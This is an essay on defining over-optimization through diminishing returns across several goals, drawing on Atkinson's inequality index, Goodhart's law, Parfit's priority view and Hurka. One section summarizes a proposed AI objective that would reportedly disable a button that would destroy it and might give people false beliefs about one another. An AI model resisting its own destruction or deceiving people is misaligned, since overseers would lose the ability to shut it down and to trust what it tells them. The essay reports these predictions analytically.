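# Diminishing returns across several goals as a definition of over-optimizing

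## What it means to over-optimize when there are several goals

Optimizing means looking for the option that does best by some standard, such as the weight of a wing or a hospital's waiting times. People use "over-optimizing" to complain that someone has taken this too far, but the word has no settled definition. One proposal borrows the idea of diminishing returns from economics. On this view, an agent (any person or system that makes choices) over-optimizes when it pursues one goal and neglects the others. It can avoid this by combining its goals in a formula where each further gain in a goal counts for less than the last.

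The complaint that someone is over-optimizing is puzzling at first. *Don't Over-Optimize Things* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) starts by defining "optimize" as making something as good as possible, and remarks that this is hard to argue with. If a score captures everything that matters, a higher score is better, and advice to stop short of the highest one looks like advice to do worse. A LessWrong post, *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, met the same difficulty when it offered "You should not be short-sighted or over-optimize" as one of three moral rules. A commenter had trouble finding any concrete meaning for the rule other than failing to improve things that should be improved.

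People usually explain over-optimizing as improving one aspect of something at the expense of the whole. Someone who earns more every year but enjoys life less has too much of one part of a good life. This explains what it means to complain that someone over-optimizes, but it leaves open how the parts combine into the whole.

### Goals and the rules that combine them

Most real decisions involve several goals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want to generate electricity, supply farmers with water and avoid floods. The operators can measure some of these goals directly, but for others they need a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

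If one plan is at least as good as another on every goal and better on at least one, it is the better plan, and no formula is needed to compare them. A plan is Pareto-efficient when no available plan is better than it in this way. This test rules out wasteful plans but little else, since many very different plans usually pass it.

To choose among them, the operators need an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the scores on several goals into one overall score. The most common is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. An aggregation rule is monotone if the overall score never falls when one goal improves and the rest stay the same. It is concave, in the sense used here, if each further unit of a goal adds less than the one before. (Mathematicians also count the weighted sum as concave, as a borderline case.) *The Golden Mean as Concavity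 of Objective Functions*, an earlier post on Miles Kimball's blog, also describes moderation in terms of concavity.

### Ten hours, money and wellbeing

Suppose someone has ten free hours and, for now, cares only about money and wellbeing. An hour of paid work brings 3 units of money, and an hour with friends or asleep brings 2 units of wellbeing.

An agent that maximizes an equally weighted sum of money and wellbeing will spend all ten hours on work, because each hour moved from wellbeing to work loses 2 units of wellbeing and gains 3 of money, from the first hour to the tenth. This is a corner solution, an optimum that gives everything to one goal and nothing to another. Adjusting the weights does not help much. The agent still spends all ten hours on work until the weights reach 40% on money and 60% on wellbeing, where every split ties. Past that point, all ten hours go to wellbeing.

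Now suppose the agent's score is the logarithm of money plus the logarithm of wellbeing. Logarithms rise steeply at first and then flatten, so going from 3 to 6 units of money adds 0.69 to the score, but going from 27 to 30 adds only 0.11. With *h* hours of work, the score is ln(3*h*) + ln(2(10 − *h*)). More work raises the money term at the rate 1/*h* and lowers the wellbeing term at the rate 1/(10 − *h*). The score is highest when these rates are equal, at five hours of work, which gives 15 units of money and 10 of wellbeing.

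| How the agent chooses | Hours on money | Hours on wellbeing | Money | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 6 | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Sum of logarithms | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Stops after six hours | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Many rules are concave, including square roots and logarithms. Square roots flatten more slowly, so the agent spends more of its time on the goal with the better hourly yield than it would with logarithms. How fast the gains should shrink is a separate choice. Atkinson's formula, covered in the next section, expresses that choice as one number.

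The concave rules all score a mixture of two profiles higher than the average of the two profiles' scores. The five-and-five split lies exactly halfway between the two corners, (30, 0) and (0, 20). Under the equal-weight sum it scores 25, the average of the corners' 30 and 20. Under square roots it scores about 7.0, while the corners average about 5.0. In general, a strictly concave rule *f* satisfies *f*(½*x* + ½*y*) > ½*f*(*x*) + ½*f*(*y*) for any two different profiles *x* and *y*.

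The first three rows of the table are all Pareto-efficient. There is a short proof. Each of those rules gives a strictly higher score whenever one goal improves and the other holds steady, so if some other split beat the chosen one outright, it would have scored higher and the agent would have picked it. The last row fails the test. That agent decides it has "enough" and leaves four hours empty, when it could have had more of both goods. This is plain underperformance, and it is what the LessWrong commenter feared the advice amounted to. One might protest that empty hours are restful. Then rest is a goal too, and it belongs in the sum. (Satisficing, the policy of settling for good enough, has better defences than this one, and they come later.)

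Uneven effort doesn't always mean neglecting a goal. Hayes and colleagues point out that a weighted sum is typically the right rule for goods traded on an open market, since prices fix what each unit is worth. If our agent could trade money for wellbeing one for one, it should work all ten hours, spend half its earnings on wellbeing and finish with 15 of each, which beats the five-and-five split outright.

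A balanced result doesn't require a concave rule either. If pay dropped to 1 unit an hour after the sixth hour, the equal-weight agent would stop work at six and turn to wellbeing, because the returns from work would themselves diminish without the formula having to make them. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, isolates this effect of shape. He ran 99 different weightings through each of two artificial design problems, each with two quantities to minimize, much like an aircraft's mass and drag. Where the curve of best available designs bowed away from the ideal, the weighted sum chose a design at one end or the other, although a balanced design existed at about 0.56 on both quantities. Rules that depend mainly on the worse quantity could reach the middle. The ten-hours example is on the border between his two cases because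 its possible splits form a straight line.

### The balanced agent still maximizes

The agent with the logarithms uses every hour and takes the split with the highest score under its own rule. It ends with 25 total units, though it could have had 30. It maximizes as thoroughly as the agent that ended with no wellbeing, but it maximizes a different quantity.

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue for concave combinations of goals in AI systems trained by reward. A reader asked whether computing a list of values V and passing it through a formula S was not just ordinary single-goal maximizing of S(V). The reply was partly that the label is a matter of semantics, and partly that their method keeps the goals apart during learning and combines them only when the system picks an action. The reader saw more value in people being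 able to inspect the separate scores and change the formula while the system runs. Both seem real advantages, but neither comes from concavity. The reader was right that this is single-goal maximizing. Hayes and colleagues say the same of any known formula of this kind, because it ranks all the options on one scale. Current technical work also treats concave rules this way. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the concave function as the thing to optimize, and as appealing because it encodes preferences such as fairness or caution about risk.

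If concavity separates a balanced agent from an over-optimizing one, then an agent over-optimizes by using the wrong formula, not by trying too hard. Calling the formula wrong requires a premise about value. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that people expect harm from single-minded maximizing because of things they already know about what they want, including that it has diminishing returns. For someone who valued every unit equally, 30 and 0 would be the correct answer.

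Holden Karnofsky, a funder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), puts more of the blame on maximizing itself. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he argues that anyone maximizing X will by default shortchange everything else, including things whose importance they have not noticed. He also raises the objection that if this neglect is bad by the right standard, proper maximizing would have avoided it. His appendix gives two answers. First, he thinks honesty and trust are good in themselves as well as useful. Second, promoting a goal across a whole community can damage the goal, even when it is sound. Adding honesty to the list of goals can address the first answer. The second is harder to address because it concerns how fallible people use a standard, and they could also misuse one with diminishing returns.

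### The other meaning: Goodhart's law

People also use "over-optimizing" to describe a problem with the measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. An agent that optimizes a proxy hard tends to exploit the differences between the proxy and the goal, so the score can keep rising while performance on the goal stalls or gets worse.

The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating it and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing the reformulation. Strathern's article, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), was about the auditing of British universities, an example that is still relevant. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes academics in the same system managing their publication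 portfolios and optimizing their teaching indicators.

Cotton-Barratt gives the example of Bob, an assistant whose boss, Alice, asks him to get her to a meeting in a nearby city as fast as possible. A taxi takes 90 minutes, a helicopter 65, and a driver who ignores the speed limit 60. Bob then considers clearing the street for a private jet and having Alice skydive onto the hotel roof. Each plan is faster than the last but worse overall. *Don't Over-Optimize Things* recommends some mix of thinking harder about the purpose and optimizing less hard.

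One could describe Bob's mistake as neglect, since he ignored safety, cost and the law, but that description doesn't fit every case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which uses "overoptimization" in this second sense, considers a program that grades written answers. If informative answers also tend to be long, the program may come to reward length, and selecting hard for high grades then yields longer answers that are no better. This happens because the program measures the goal inaccurately, not because anyone left the goal out.

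How much damage this does depends on the errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi model the proxy as the goal plus an error. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, pushing the proxy up keeps pushing the goal up, even though the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero. In their other case, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors go with low values of the goal, so pushing the proxy up drives the goal to its minimum. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves in a formal model that an agent of limited ability can do some good with an imperfect proxy where a sufficiently capable one would cause a catastrophe.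 An agent could therefore be right to do less, because accepting a lower score on the proxy may achieve more of the goal.

Concavity does not provide this kind of restraint. Suppose a fitness tracker credits the agent with ten hours to divide with 2 units of wellbeing for every hour of exercise, but the real benefit stops after two hours. The logarithmic agent still exercises for five hours, so the tracker records 10 units of wellbeing when the agent gets only 4. If it had exercised for two hours and worked for eight, it would have had the same wellbeing and earned 24 units of money instead of 15. The tracker's error does not affect the equal-weight agent, which spends all ten hours working.

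### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow come from fields with little in common, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Does the rule stop neglect? The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under that rule no amount of money makes up for having no wellbeing. Under the weighted sum, enough money makes up for anything.

2. Does the rule ever prefer less for nothing? A monotone rule never does. Concavity alone gives no such guarantee: a score that climbs to a peak at 15 units of money and then falls is concave, and an agent following it would turn down free money.

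3. Does the result depend on arbitrary units? Record money in units twice as large, so that an hour earns 1.5, and the equal-weight agent moves all ten hours from work to wellbeing. The logarithmic split stays put, but it does depend on where the count begins. If the agent already has 30 units saved and includes them, it should not work at all. That looks extreme only to someone who ignores the savings. Kimball's blog post makes a similar point about young savers who put every contribution into risky assets: the choice is moderate once they count their future earnings as part of the portfolio.

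4. Does the rule survive a faulty measure or a missing goal? An essay from the Prindle Institute considers the suggestion that people who optimize their lives merely have an incomplete list of goods, and could try "balancemaxxing" over a fuller one. It then cites the author Ian Bogost, who observes that much of the enjoyment of cooking a meal makes no sense in terms of goals and outcomes. An aggregation rule works only on the scores that go into it, and it is not obvious what score anyone would enter for that.

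## Atkinson's inequality index, moved from people to goals

Economists have studied a similar problem for a century, with people in place of goals. They wanted a score for comparing income distributions that reflects both how much money there is and how evenly people hold it. The British economist Anthony Atkinson supplied one in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970). His formula uses a single number for the strength of diminishing returns and expresses the cost of unevenness as a share of income.

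### From Dalton's rainfall to Atkinson's formula

Half a century earlier, Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, had argued that economists should care about uneven incomes because they reduce welfare, as a farmer cares about uneven rainfall because it reduces the crop. He objected to treating income like a bodily trait whose spread a biologist might record. He assumed that everyone gets welfare from income in the same way, that each further pound brings less of it, and that welfare adds up across people. Under these assumptions, a fixed sum of money produces the most welfare when people share it equally. Dalton defined inequality as the welfare that an equal split would bring, divided by the welfare people actually have.

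Since nobody knew the exact link between income and welfare, Dalton also proposed a test for any measure of inequality. If a richer person gives money to a poorer one, and the gift is smaller than the gap between their incomes, inequality should fall. This is called the principle of transfers, or the Pigou–Dalton principle, after Dalton and his fellow economist Arthur Pigou. For example, moving 2 units from the higher value to the lower one in the profile (1, 9) gives (3, 7), which any measure that obeys the principle must rate as more equal. Some familiar measures fail the test. The average distance from the mean, for instance, stays the same if the state taxes people just above the mean to pay for, in Dalton's example, "additional comforts for millionaires".

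Another weakness of Dalton's own ratio is that it can change with the units of income. If welfare is the logarithm of income, the ratio for (1, 9) is ln 5 / ln 3, about 1.46. In units a tenth of the size, the same incomes are (10, 90), and the ratio falls to ln 50 / ln 30, about 1.15, unless we also rescale the income at which welfare counts as zero.

Atkinson found the remedy in the theory of choice under risk, according to Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*. An investor can ask which certain payment would be as good as a gamble. Atkinson asked which income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. He called this the equally distributed equivalent. His index is the proportion by which it falls short of the mean:

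*A* = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent) / (mean)

Both quantities are in units of income, so the welfare scale and its zero point drop out.

The index still needs a rule for judging distributions. Atkinson required that the index stay the same when everyone's income rises in the same proportion. Among rules that add up a separate term for each person, this leaves only powers and the logarithm, as Aaberge and colleagues explain. For incomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the equivalent is

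[ (*x*₁^(1−ε) + … + *x*ₙ^(1−ε)) / *n* ]^(1/(1−ε))

where ε is the inequality aversion. At ε = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and evenness counts for nothing. At ε = 1 the exponents break down (the outer one divides by zero), but as ε approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is what a sum of logarithms gives. As ε grows without limit, the smallest income dominates the sum and the equivalent approaches that income.

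The profile (1, 9) has a mean of 5. Its equivalent at ε = 0.5 is ((√1 + √9)/2)² = 4, at ε = 1 it is √(1 × 9) = 3, and at ε = 2 it is 2/(1/1 + 1/9) = 1.8.

| ε | Equivalent level of (1, 9) | Index | Value of a small gain at 1, compared with the same gain at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | equal |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 3 times |
| 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 9 times |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 81 times |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.80 | no finite multiple |

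To help people choose ε, Atkinson proposed imagining a leaky bucket that carries money from a richer person to a poorer one. The more leakage a judge would tolerate, the higher their ε. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, works through the case where one person has twice the income of the other. At ε = 1, the judge would take a dollar from the richer person even if only 50 cents arrived. At ε = 0.2, the judge would accept a leak of at most 13 cents. Atkinson found that the ranking of countries by inequality changed substantially as he raised ε.

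Atkinson's curve describes how a judge ranks distributions and requires no measurement of anyone's welfare, whereas Dalton's described how much welfare people get from money. That makes Atkinson's easier to apply to goals, where the judge is the person deciding how much evenness matters.

### The index as a measure of over-optimizing

Now suppose that 1 and 9 are one agent's scores for wellbeing and money. At ε = 1, the agent would be equally well off with 3 of each. It has 10 units in total but gets the benefit of only 6, so the imbalance wastes 40% of what it has. This measure of over-optimizing is attractive because it gives a number instead of a vague complaint that someone went too far.

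The index measures imbalance between an agent's scores but doesn't detect idleness. In the ten-hours example, the agent that ended with (30, 0) has an index of 1 at ε = 1, the highest possible. The agent that ended with (15, 10) has an index of 0.02, and so does the one that quit early with (9, 6), because its scores are in the same proportion. The equivalent level does differ between these two agents. It is about 12.2 for the one that used all its time and 7.3 for the one that quit.

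The lowest index also doesn't give the best result. Four hours of work would give 12 of each good and an index of exactly zero, but the equivalent level, 12, is slightly below that of the five-and-five split, because equalizing the amounts takes time from the good that an hour yields more of. If any imbalance counted as over-optimizing, the best available choice would often count as over-optimized.

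An agent that tried to minimize the index would go further wrong, since the index can rise when things get better. If the agent with (1, 9) receives 7 more units of money for free, its equivalent level at ε = 1 rises from 3 to 4, but its index also rises, from 0.40 to 0.53. Creedy gives a formula for what he calls the pivotal income. A small gain for someone below it lowers the index, and a small gain for someone above it raises the index. At ε = 1 the pivotal income is the mean. As ε rises further, it falls towards the lowest income, so even some fairly poor people raise the index by earning more. In one of his examples, eight people have incomes from 5 to 1,000, and an increase from 20 to 25 for the third poorest raises the index once ε passes 3.9.

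An agent should therefore maximize the equivalent level and use the index afterwards for diagnosis. The equivalent level equals the mean multiplied by one minus the index, so it can be low because the agent has too little overall or because its goods are spread too unevenly across its goals, and only the latter resembles over-optimizing.

### Evenness without destroying anything

Atkinson's rule is monotone, meaning that for any finite ε and positive scores, the equivalent level rises whenever one score rises and the others stay the same. (When ε is above 1, *x*^(1−ε) falls as *x* rises, but the outer exponent is also negative, so the equivalent level still rises.) The rule therefore never favours lowering one score just to make the scores more even, which answers the worry that advice against over-optimizing is advice to do worse.

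A rule that subtracts a penalty for unevenness can reward an agent for destroying a good, even when nobody gains. Suppose the score is the mean minus half the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The profile (1, 9) has a mean of 5 and a variance of 16, so it scores 5 − 8 = −3. The profile (1, 1) has a mean of 1 and no variance, so it scores 1. An agent with (1, 9) would therefore raise its score by destroying 8 units of the second good. Philosophers call the same move among people "levelling down".

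This penalty rule is one of the concave scores that rise to a peak and then fall. Starting from (1, 1), the score rises until the second good reaches 3, then falls with every further unit. A smaller penalty only moves the peak further out, to 11 if the rule subtracts a tenth of the variance instead of half. Whether the agent should keep its goods also depends on the units. If we record both goods in units ten times as large, (1, 9) becomes (0.1, 0.9) and scores 0.42, while (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 0.1) and scores 0.1, so the agent should now keep its goods.

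Some penalties are harmless. The equivalent level is the mean minus a penalty equal to the mean multiplied by the index. This penalty never grows faster than the mean, so a free gain cannot lower the score.

Atkinson's rule does permit waste in some extreme cases. When ε is infinite, (1, 9) and (1, 1) tie. When ε is 1 or more and one goal is at zero, the equivalent level is zero whatever the levels of the others. An agent in either position has no reason to destroy or collect anything. Breaking ties in favour of the profile with more would fix this.

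The charge of underperformance is harder to make when the choice is between (1, 9) and (4, 4), because an agent that picks (4, 4) gives up 5 units of one good to get 3 of the other. At ε = 1 the equivalent levels are 3 and 4, so the rule picks (4, 4), although its total is 8 rather than 10. If the units are dollars and the goods belong to two people, 40% of the money taken from the richer person is lost in the transfer. A judge with ε below 0.5 would refuse the exchange, a judge with ε above 0.5 would make it, and at exactly 0.5 the profiles tie. People who disagree about whether the 2 lost dollars were wasted therefore disagree about how much more a dollar matters to the poorer person. If the money could be transferred without loss, every judge with a positive ε would prefer (5, 5) to both profiles.

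When goals are of different kinds, even saying that one profile has a lower total than another means little, because the comparison depends on the units. The balanced profile (4, 4) has a lower total than (1, 9), but if we measure the first goal in units half the size, the profiles become (8, 4) and (2, 9), and the balanced one has the higher total, 12 against 11.

### No common unit and no natural zero

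That reversal arises because goals, unlike incomes, can be measured in different units. Atkinson could assume that everyone's income is in the same currency. He required the index to stay the same when all incomes are rescaled together, such as by a switch from pounds to pence. That requirement does not cover changing only the unit of money when combining money with wellbeing.

If an agent multiplies one goal's scores by *k*, that goal's term in the sum grows by a factor of *k*^(1−ε). At ε = 0.5, recording money in cents instead of dollars makes the money term 10 times as large. At ε = 2, it makes the term a hundredth as large. At ε = 1, the terms are logarithms, and ln(*kx*) = ln *k* + ln *x*, so rescaling adds the same constant to every option and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

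The ten-hours example shows how far doubling the unit of money can move a decision at each value of ε.

| ε | Best hours of work if an hour earns 3 | Best hours of work if the same pay counts as 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| ∞ | 4 | 5.7 |

The agent's life is the same in each column. Even the rule based only on the worst-off goal gives two answers, because which goal is worst off depends on the units.

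At ε = 1, the agent uses logarithms, and its choices don't depend on the units in which each goal is measured. But a real change in pay enters the formula in the same way as a change of unit, so the agent ignores that too. It works five hours whether an hour earns 3 units or 300. Its index, however, does depend on the units. If the first goal of (1, 9) is counted in units a ninth of the size, the profile becomes (9, 9) and the index falls to zero. The agent can therefore use the geometric mean to choose without settling on units, but nobody can use the index to measure how badly it has over-optimized without settling on them first.

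At other values of ε, if a change of unit multiplies a goal's amounts by *k*, multiplying that goal's weight by *k*^(ε−1) restores the original choices. Units therefore cause trouble only when people set the weights without considering them, such as when someone gives every goal a weight of one because that looks neutral. Equal weights often are neutral between people, since most accounts of fairness treat (1, 9) and (9, 1) alike. But there is no such reason to treat 9 units of money and 1 of wellbeing like 1 unit of money and 9 of wellbeing.

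Weights cannot fix the problem of an arbitrary zero point. An income of zero means no income, but a score of zero on a questionnaire is usually just where the designers started counting. If they had started at 10 instead, (1, 9) would become (11, 19), (4, 4) would become (14, 14), and at ε = 1 the lopsided profile would then win, 14.5 to 14. Logarithms and powers depend on ratios, which are meaningless without a true zero. Dalton had this difficulty even with money, because his logarithm applied only to income above "bare subsistence", a level he admitted was not easy to estimate. The Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines health, education and income, sets its zero points by convention.

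Even the principle of transfers no longer applies literally. A unit can't be moved from salary to friendship the way a dollar can be moved from a rich person to a poor one. An agent can only move time or effort between goals, and the amount it gains on one goal has no fixed relation to the amount it loses on another.

Atkinson later worked on wellbeing with several dimensions, first in a 1981 paper on incomes in two periods and then with François Bourguignon. As Aaberge and colleagues describe it, the approach was to look for comparisons on which every function in a class agrees, such as all functions that rise with each dimension at a diminishing rate. These comparisons don't need a common unit, because rescaling a dimension turns one function in the class into another. Applied to a single agent's goals, though, the approach leaves almost everything undecided. The class includes functions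 that put almost all the weight on money and others that put almost all of it on wellbeing, and these agree only where the Pareto test already gives an answer.

### An AI objective built on the same rule

A recent proposal in AI safety uses a rule like Atkinson's and avoids part of the trouble with units by measuring people's ability to reach goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for an AI system that doesn't require guessing what people currently want. The objective is to keep people able to reach whatever goals they might have, and to share this ability fairly among them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of the formula from axioms.

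The calculation starts with the chance that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. This chance lies between 0 and 1 for every goal and every person, which gives a common scale with a true zero. A sum over possible goals gives *X*, the effective number of goals within the person's reach. The person's power is *I* = log₂ *X*, in bits. Someone who can choose for certain among eight outcomes has 3 bits, and someone with no choice has 0 bits.

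To combine people, the 2026 paper lays down these requirements:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Individualism and anonymity | Only people's levels of power count, and not who has which level |
| Strict increase | More power for anyone, with the rest unchanged, raises the score (smoothly) |
| Independence | People whose power is the same under both options do not affect the comparison |
| Disempowerment focus | Adding a person of unlimited power changes nothing |
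| Delay invariance | Discounting everyone's chances by the same factor leaves the ranking alone |
| Inequality aversion | Moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score |
| Limited trade-off | No gain to an equally powerful person can make up for some losses |
| Additivity | For a single person, power over two unrelated situations adds up |

The requirements down to disempowerment focus force the score to depend on a sum with one term per person. Delay invariance then does the work that rescaling did for Atkinson. A common delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and only a few functions keep their rankings under such a shift. Either inequality aversion or limited trade-off picks out one family among them, and additivity fixes the outer logarithm. The result is

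*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

with the sum running over people and ξ greater than zero. Since 2^(−ξ*I*) equals *X*^(−ξ), this ranks any fixed group of people just as Atkinson's equivalent level does with ε = 1 + ξ, applied to the number of goals each can reach. The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1, which corresponds to ε = 2. Dalton had favoured the same curve for income, because he thought welfare should approach a ceiling as people grow rich.

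The axioms require ε to exceed 1 because they apply the transfer principle to bits. Suppose two people have 1 and 16 options, which is 0 and 4 bits. Moving 2 bits from the second person to the first gives each 4 options, so the total falls from 17 to 8. At ε = 1 the two distributions tie, but the principle requires the even one to be strictly better. If Heitzig and Potham had applied the principle to numbers of options, any ε above zero would have satisfied it. The choice of scale therefore partly determines how much evenness matters, even when everyone agrees on the unit.

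With ξ = 1, the rule protects a person's last choice between two things against gains to one other person. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to a single option, that person's term alone is 1, so no number of options for the other can bring the sum back down to 1. But if three people start with two options each, the rule lets one lose that choice when both others end up with more than four options. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others, so ξ = 2 would cover three. They acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

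The rule is monotone, so it never takes power from one person just to bring them level with someone who has less. But it behaves oddly when the population changes, because each added person contributes a positive term to the sum and so lowers *P*, no matter how powerful that person is. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings.

Across one person's own goals, the objective favors uneven chances, the opposite of a concave rule. To calculate *X*, each goal's chance is raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1 and the results are added. The 2026 paper suggests ζ = 2. Certainty of one goal and no chance of another then counts as 1² + 0² = 1, while an even chance of each counts as only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Shifting ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the person's power, which reverses the transfer principle. This is because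 the goals are alternatives a person might pursue, and being able to rely on one is worth more than having an even chance of each. The case for a concave rule applies to goals people want at once, such as money and wellbeing, and not to a list of alternatives.

The objective's concave sum addresses the neglect of some people, but it leaves the other meaning of over-optimizing, pushing a faulty measure too far, to a separate device. Heitzig and Potham (2025) worry that their measure misses subtle aspects of power, which a system that maximized it fully might drive to bad levels. They therefore make the system choose actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely, and present this soft choice as a guard against "risks from over-optimization".

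The paper uses small formal models to predict how such a system would behave. It would offer a menu of limited length, because people make more mistakes with longer ones. If a person is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item, the best menu at ζ = 2 has about 19 items. The system would sometimes ask for confirmation. With a 10% error rate and slight impatience, asking once raises the discounted chance that the person gets what they want from about 0.89 to 0.96, and asking twice does slightly worse than asking once. The system would make binding commitments so that people could plan around it. Given resources to divide between two people, it would usually split them equally.

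Other predictions are less reassuring. The system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because losing it permanently would leave people with less power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would make them worse at reaching their goals. Rewarding evenness between people would not prevent either behaviour, because both raise the score.

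The 2025 paper tests the approach in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stands between a person and the square they want to reach. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without knowing which square the person wanted. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment did not test the rule's aversion to inequality between people.

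## The priority view and the well-rounded life

Dalton and Atkinson applied diminishing returns to income, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit applied them to wellbeing in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995). On his view, a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. That would explain why neglecting people is bad, but it is less clear that it explains why neglecting a goal is bad.

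### Benefits to people who have less

Parfit borrows a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability. The disabled child could get special treatment in the city, and the healthy child would flourish in the suburbs. Parfit puts the healthy child's wellbeing at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburbs, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburbs. The healthy child would gain five times as much from the suburbs as the disabled child would from the city. Nagel still thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, though other considerations might outweigh this.

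Each unit in these figures is an equal benefit, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. The usual explanation, that resources do more good for people who have little, does not apply here because the figures already include that effect. Parfit's Priority View is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Resources have diminishing marginal utility, and on this view utility itself has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

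Philosophers usually write the view, also known as prioritarianism, as a sum with one term per person:

*V* = *g*(*w*₁) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

Here *w* is a person's wellbeing, and *g* always rises but gets steadily less steep. If *g* is a power function or a logarithm, the sum ranks profiles in the same order as Atkinson's equivalent level, with wellbeing in place of income.

The formula can't rank the suburb and the city until someone chooses how fast *g* flattens. The suburb wins by 8 to 7.63 with square roots, and it also wins with logarithms. In Atkinson's terms, the city wins only when ε is above about 1.9. Parfit accepts that people must use their judgement about how much priority to give. The result also depends on where zero is set. If it were ten units lower, the suburb would win even at ε = 2.

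### The levelling-down objection

An egalitarian could also choose the city, but for a different reason. Parfit's "telic" egalitarians believe it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Suppose all sighted people went blind, and blind people gained nothing from it. The inequality between them would disappear, so these egalitarians must regard the change as better in one way. Parfit's levelling-down objection is that nothing about the change is good. Egalitarians can reply that they also value wellbeing and think the change much worse overall, but this still implies that it is good in one way. In the later *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Parfit calls the objection forceful but not decisive.

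The priority view avoids the levelling-down objection because each person's term in the sum depends only on that person's own level of well-being. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if no one were lower down. When sighted people go blind, their terms fall and no other term rises, so on this view nothing counts in favour of the change.

Two people could rank every profile alike and still disagree about whether going from (1, 9) to (1, 1) removes a harm. Someone who regards the unevenness that Atkinson's index measures as a harm must say that it does, while someone who only adds up *g* sees no harm to remove.

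The same disagreement affects what counts as over-optimizing. If an agent ends with 30 units of money and no wellbeing, an egalitarian about goals would object to the gap between the two. Someone who applied the priority view to goals would object only to the lack of wellbeing, which would be just as bad if the agent had no money either. An even-handed agent who stays poor in everything and an agent who pursues one goal obsessively would then have the same problem, so "over-optimizing" would be an odd name for it.

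### From separate people to goals within one life

Much of the appeal of the priority view comes from people being separate. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, treat a group as though it were one large person. A benefit to one person does not compensate another for a burden. If Nagel's parent moves to the suburb, the disabled child bears the loss and the healthy child gets the benefit.

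This doesn't apply to an agent that gives up friends for a higher salary, because the same agent bears the loss and gets the gain. Friendship isn't a person, so the agent can't treat it unfairly, just as a parent who has a duty to be fair to two children has no similar duty to be fair between gardening and chess.

Parfit's units of benefit are also difficult to apply to goals within one life. To say that a unit of money and a unit of friendship are equal benefits, we must first know how much good each does the agent. Once the units reflect that, another unit of either does the same good however much the agent already has, so it is unclear why the agent should give it less weight at higher levels. When the benefits go to different people, one possible answer is that a benefit can be equally good *for* two people and still improve the world more when it goes to one of them. Weighting goals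 this way within one life needs some other reason, and the most obvious candidate is that balance makes a life better.

### Hurka's well-rounded life

The closest philosophical precedent is Thomas Hurka's *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987). Hurka argued that, other things equal, a life that balances different goods, such as knowledge and achievement, is better than one that specializes narrowly. He used indifference curves, a tool from economics. On a graph with knowledge on one axis and achievement on the other, each curve connects lives that are equally good.

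If a unit of each good always counts the same, these lines are straight. If balance matters, they bow towards the corner where both goods are zero, because the value of more knowledge relative to more achievement depends on how much of each a person already has. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2) all lie on one curve. Someone with 2 units of knowledge and 8 of achievement could give up 4 units of achievement for 2 of knowledge and be no worse off, but someone with 4 of each would need 4 more units of knowledge to make up for losing 2 of achievement. Because the curves only rank lives, drawing them requires a way to measure each good but not a common unit for both.

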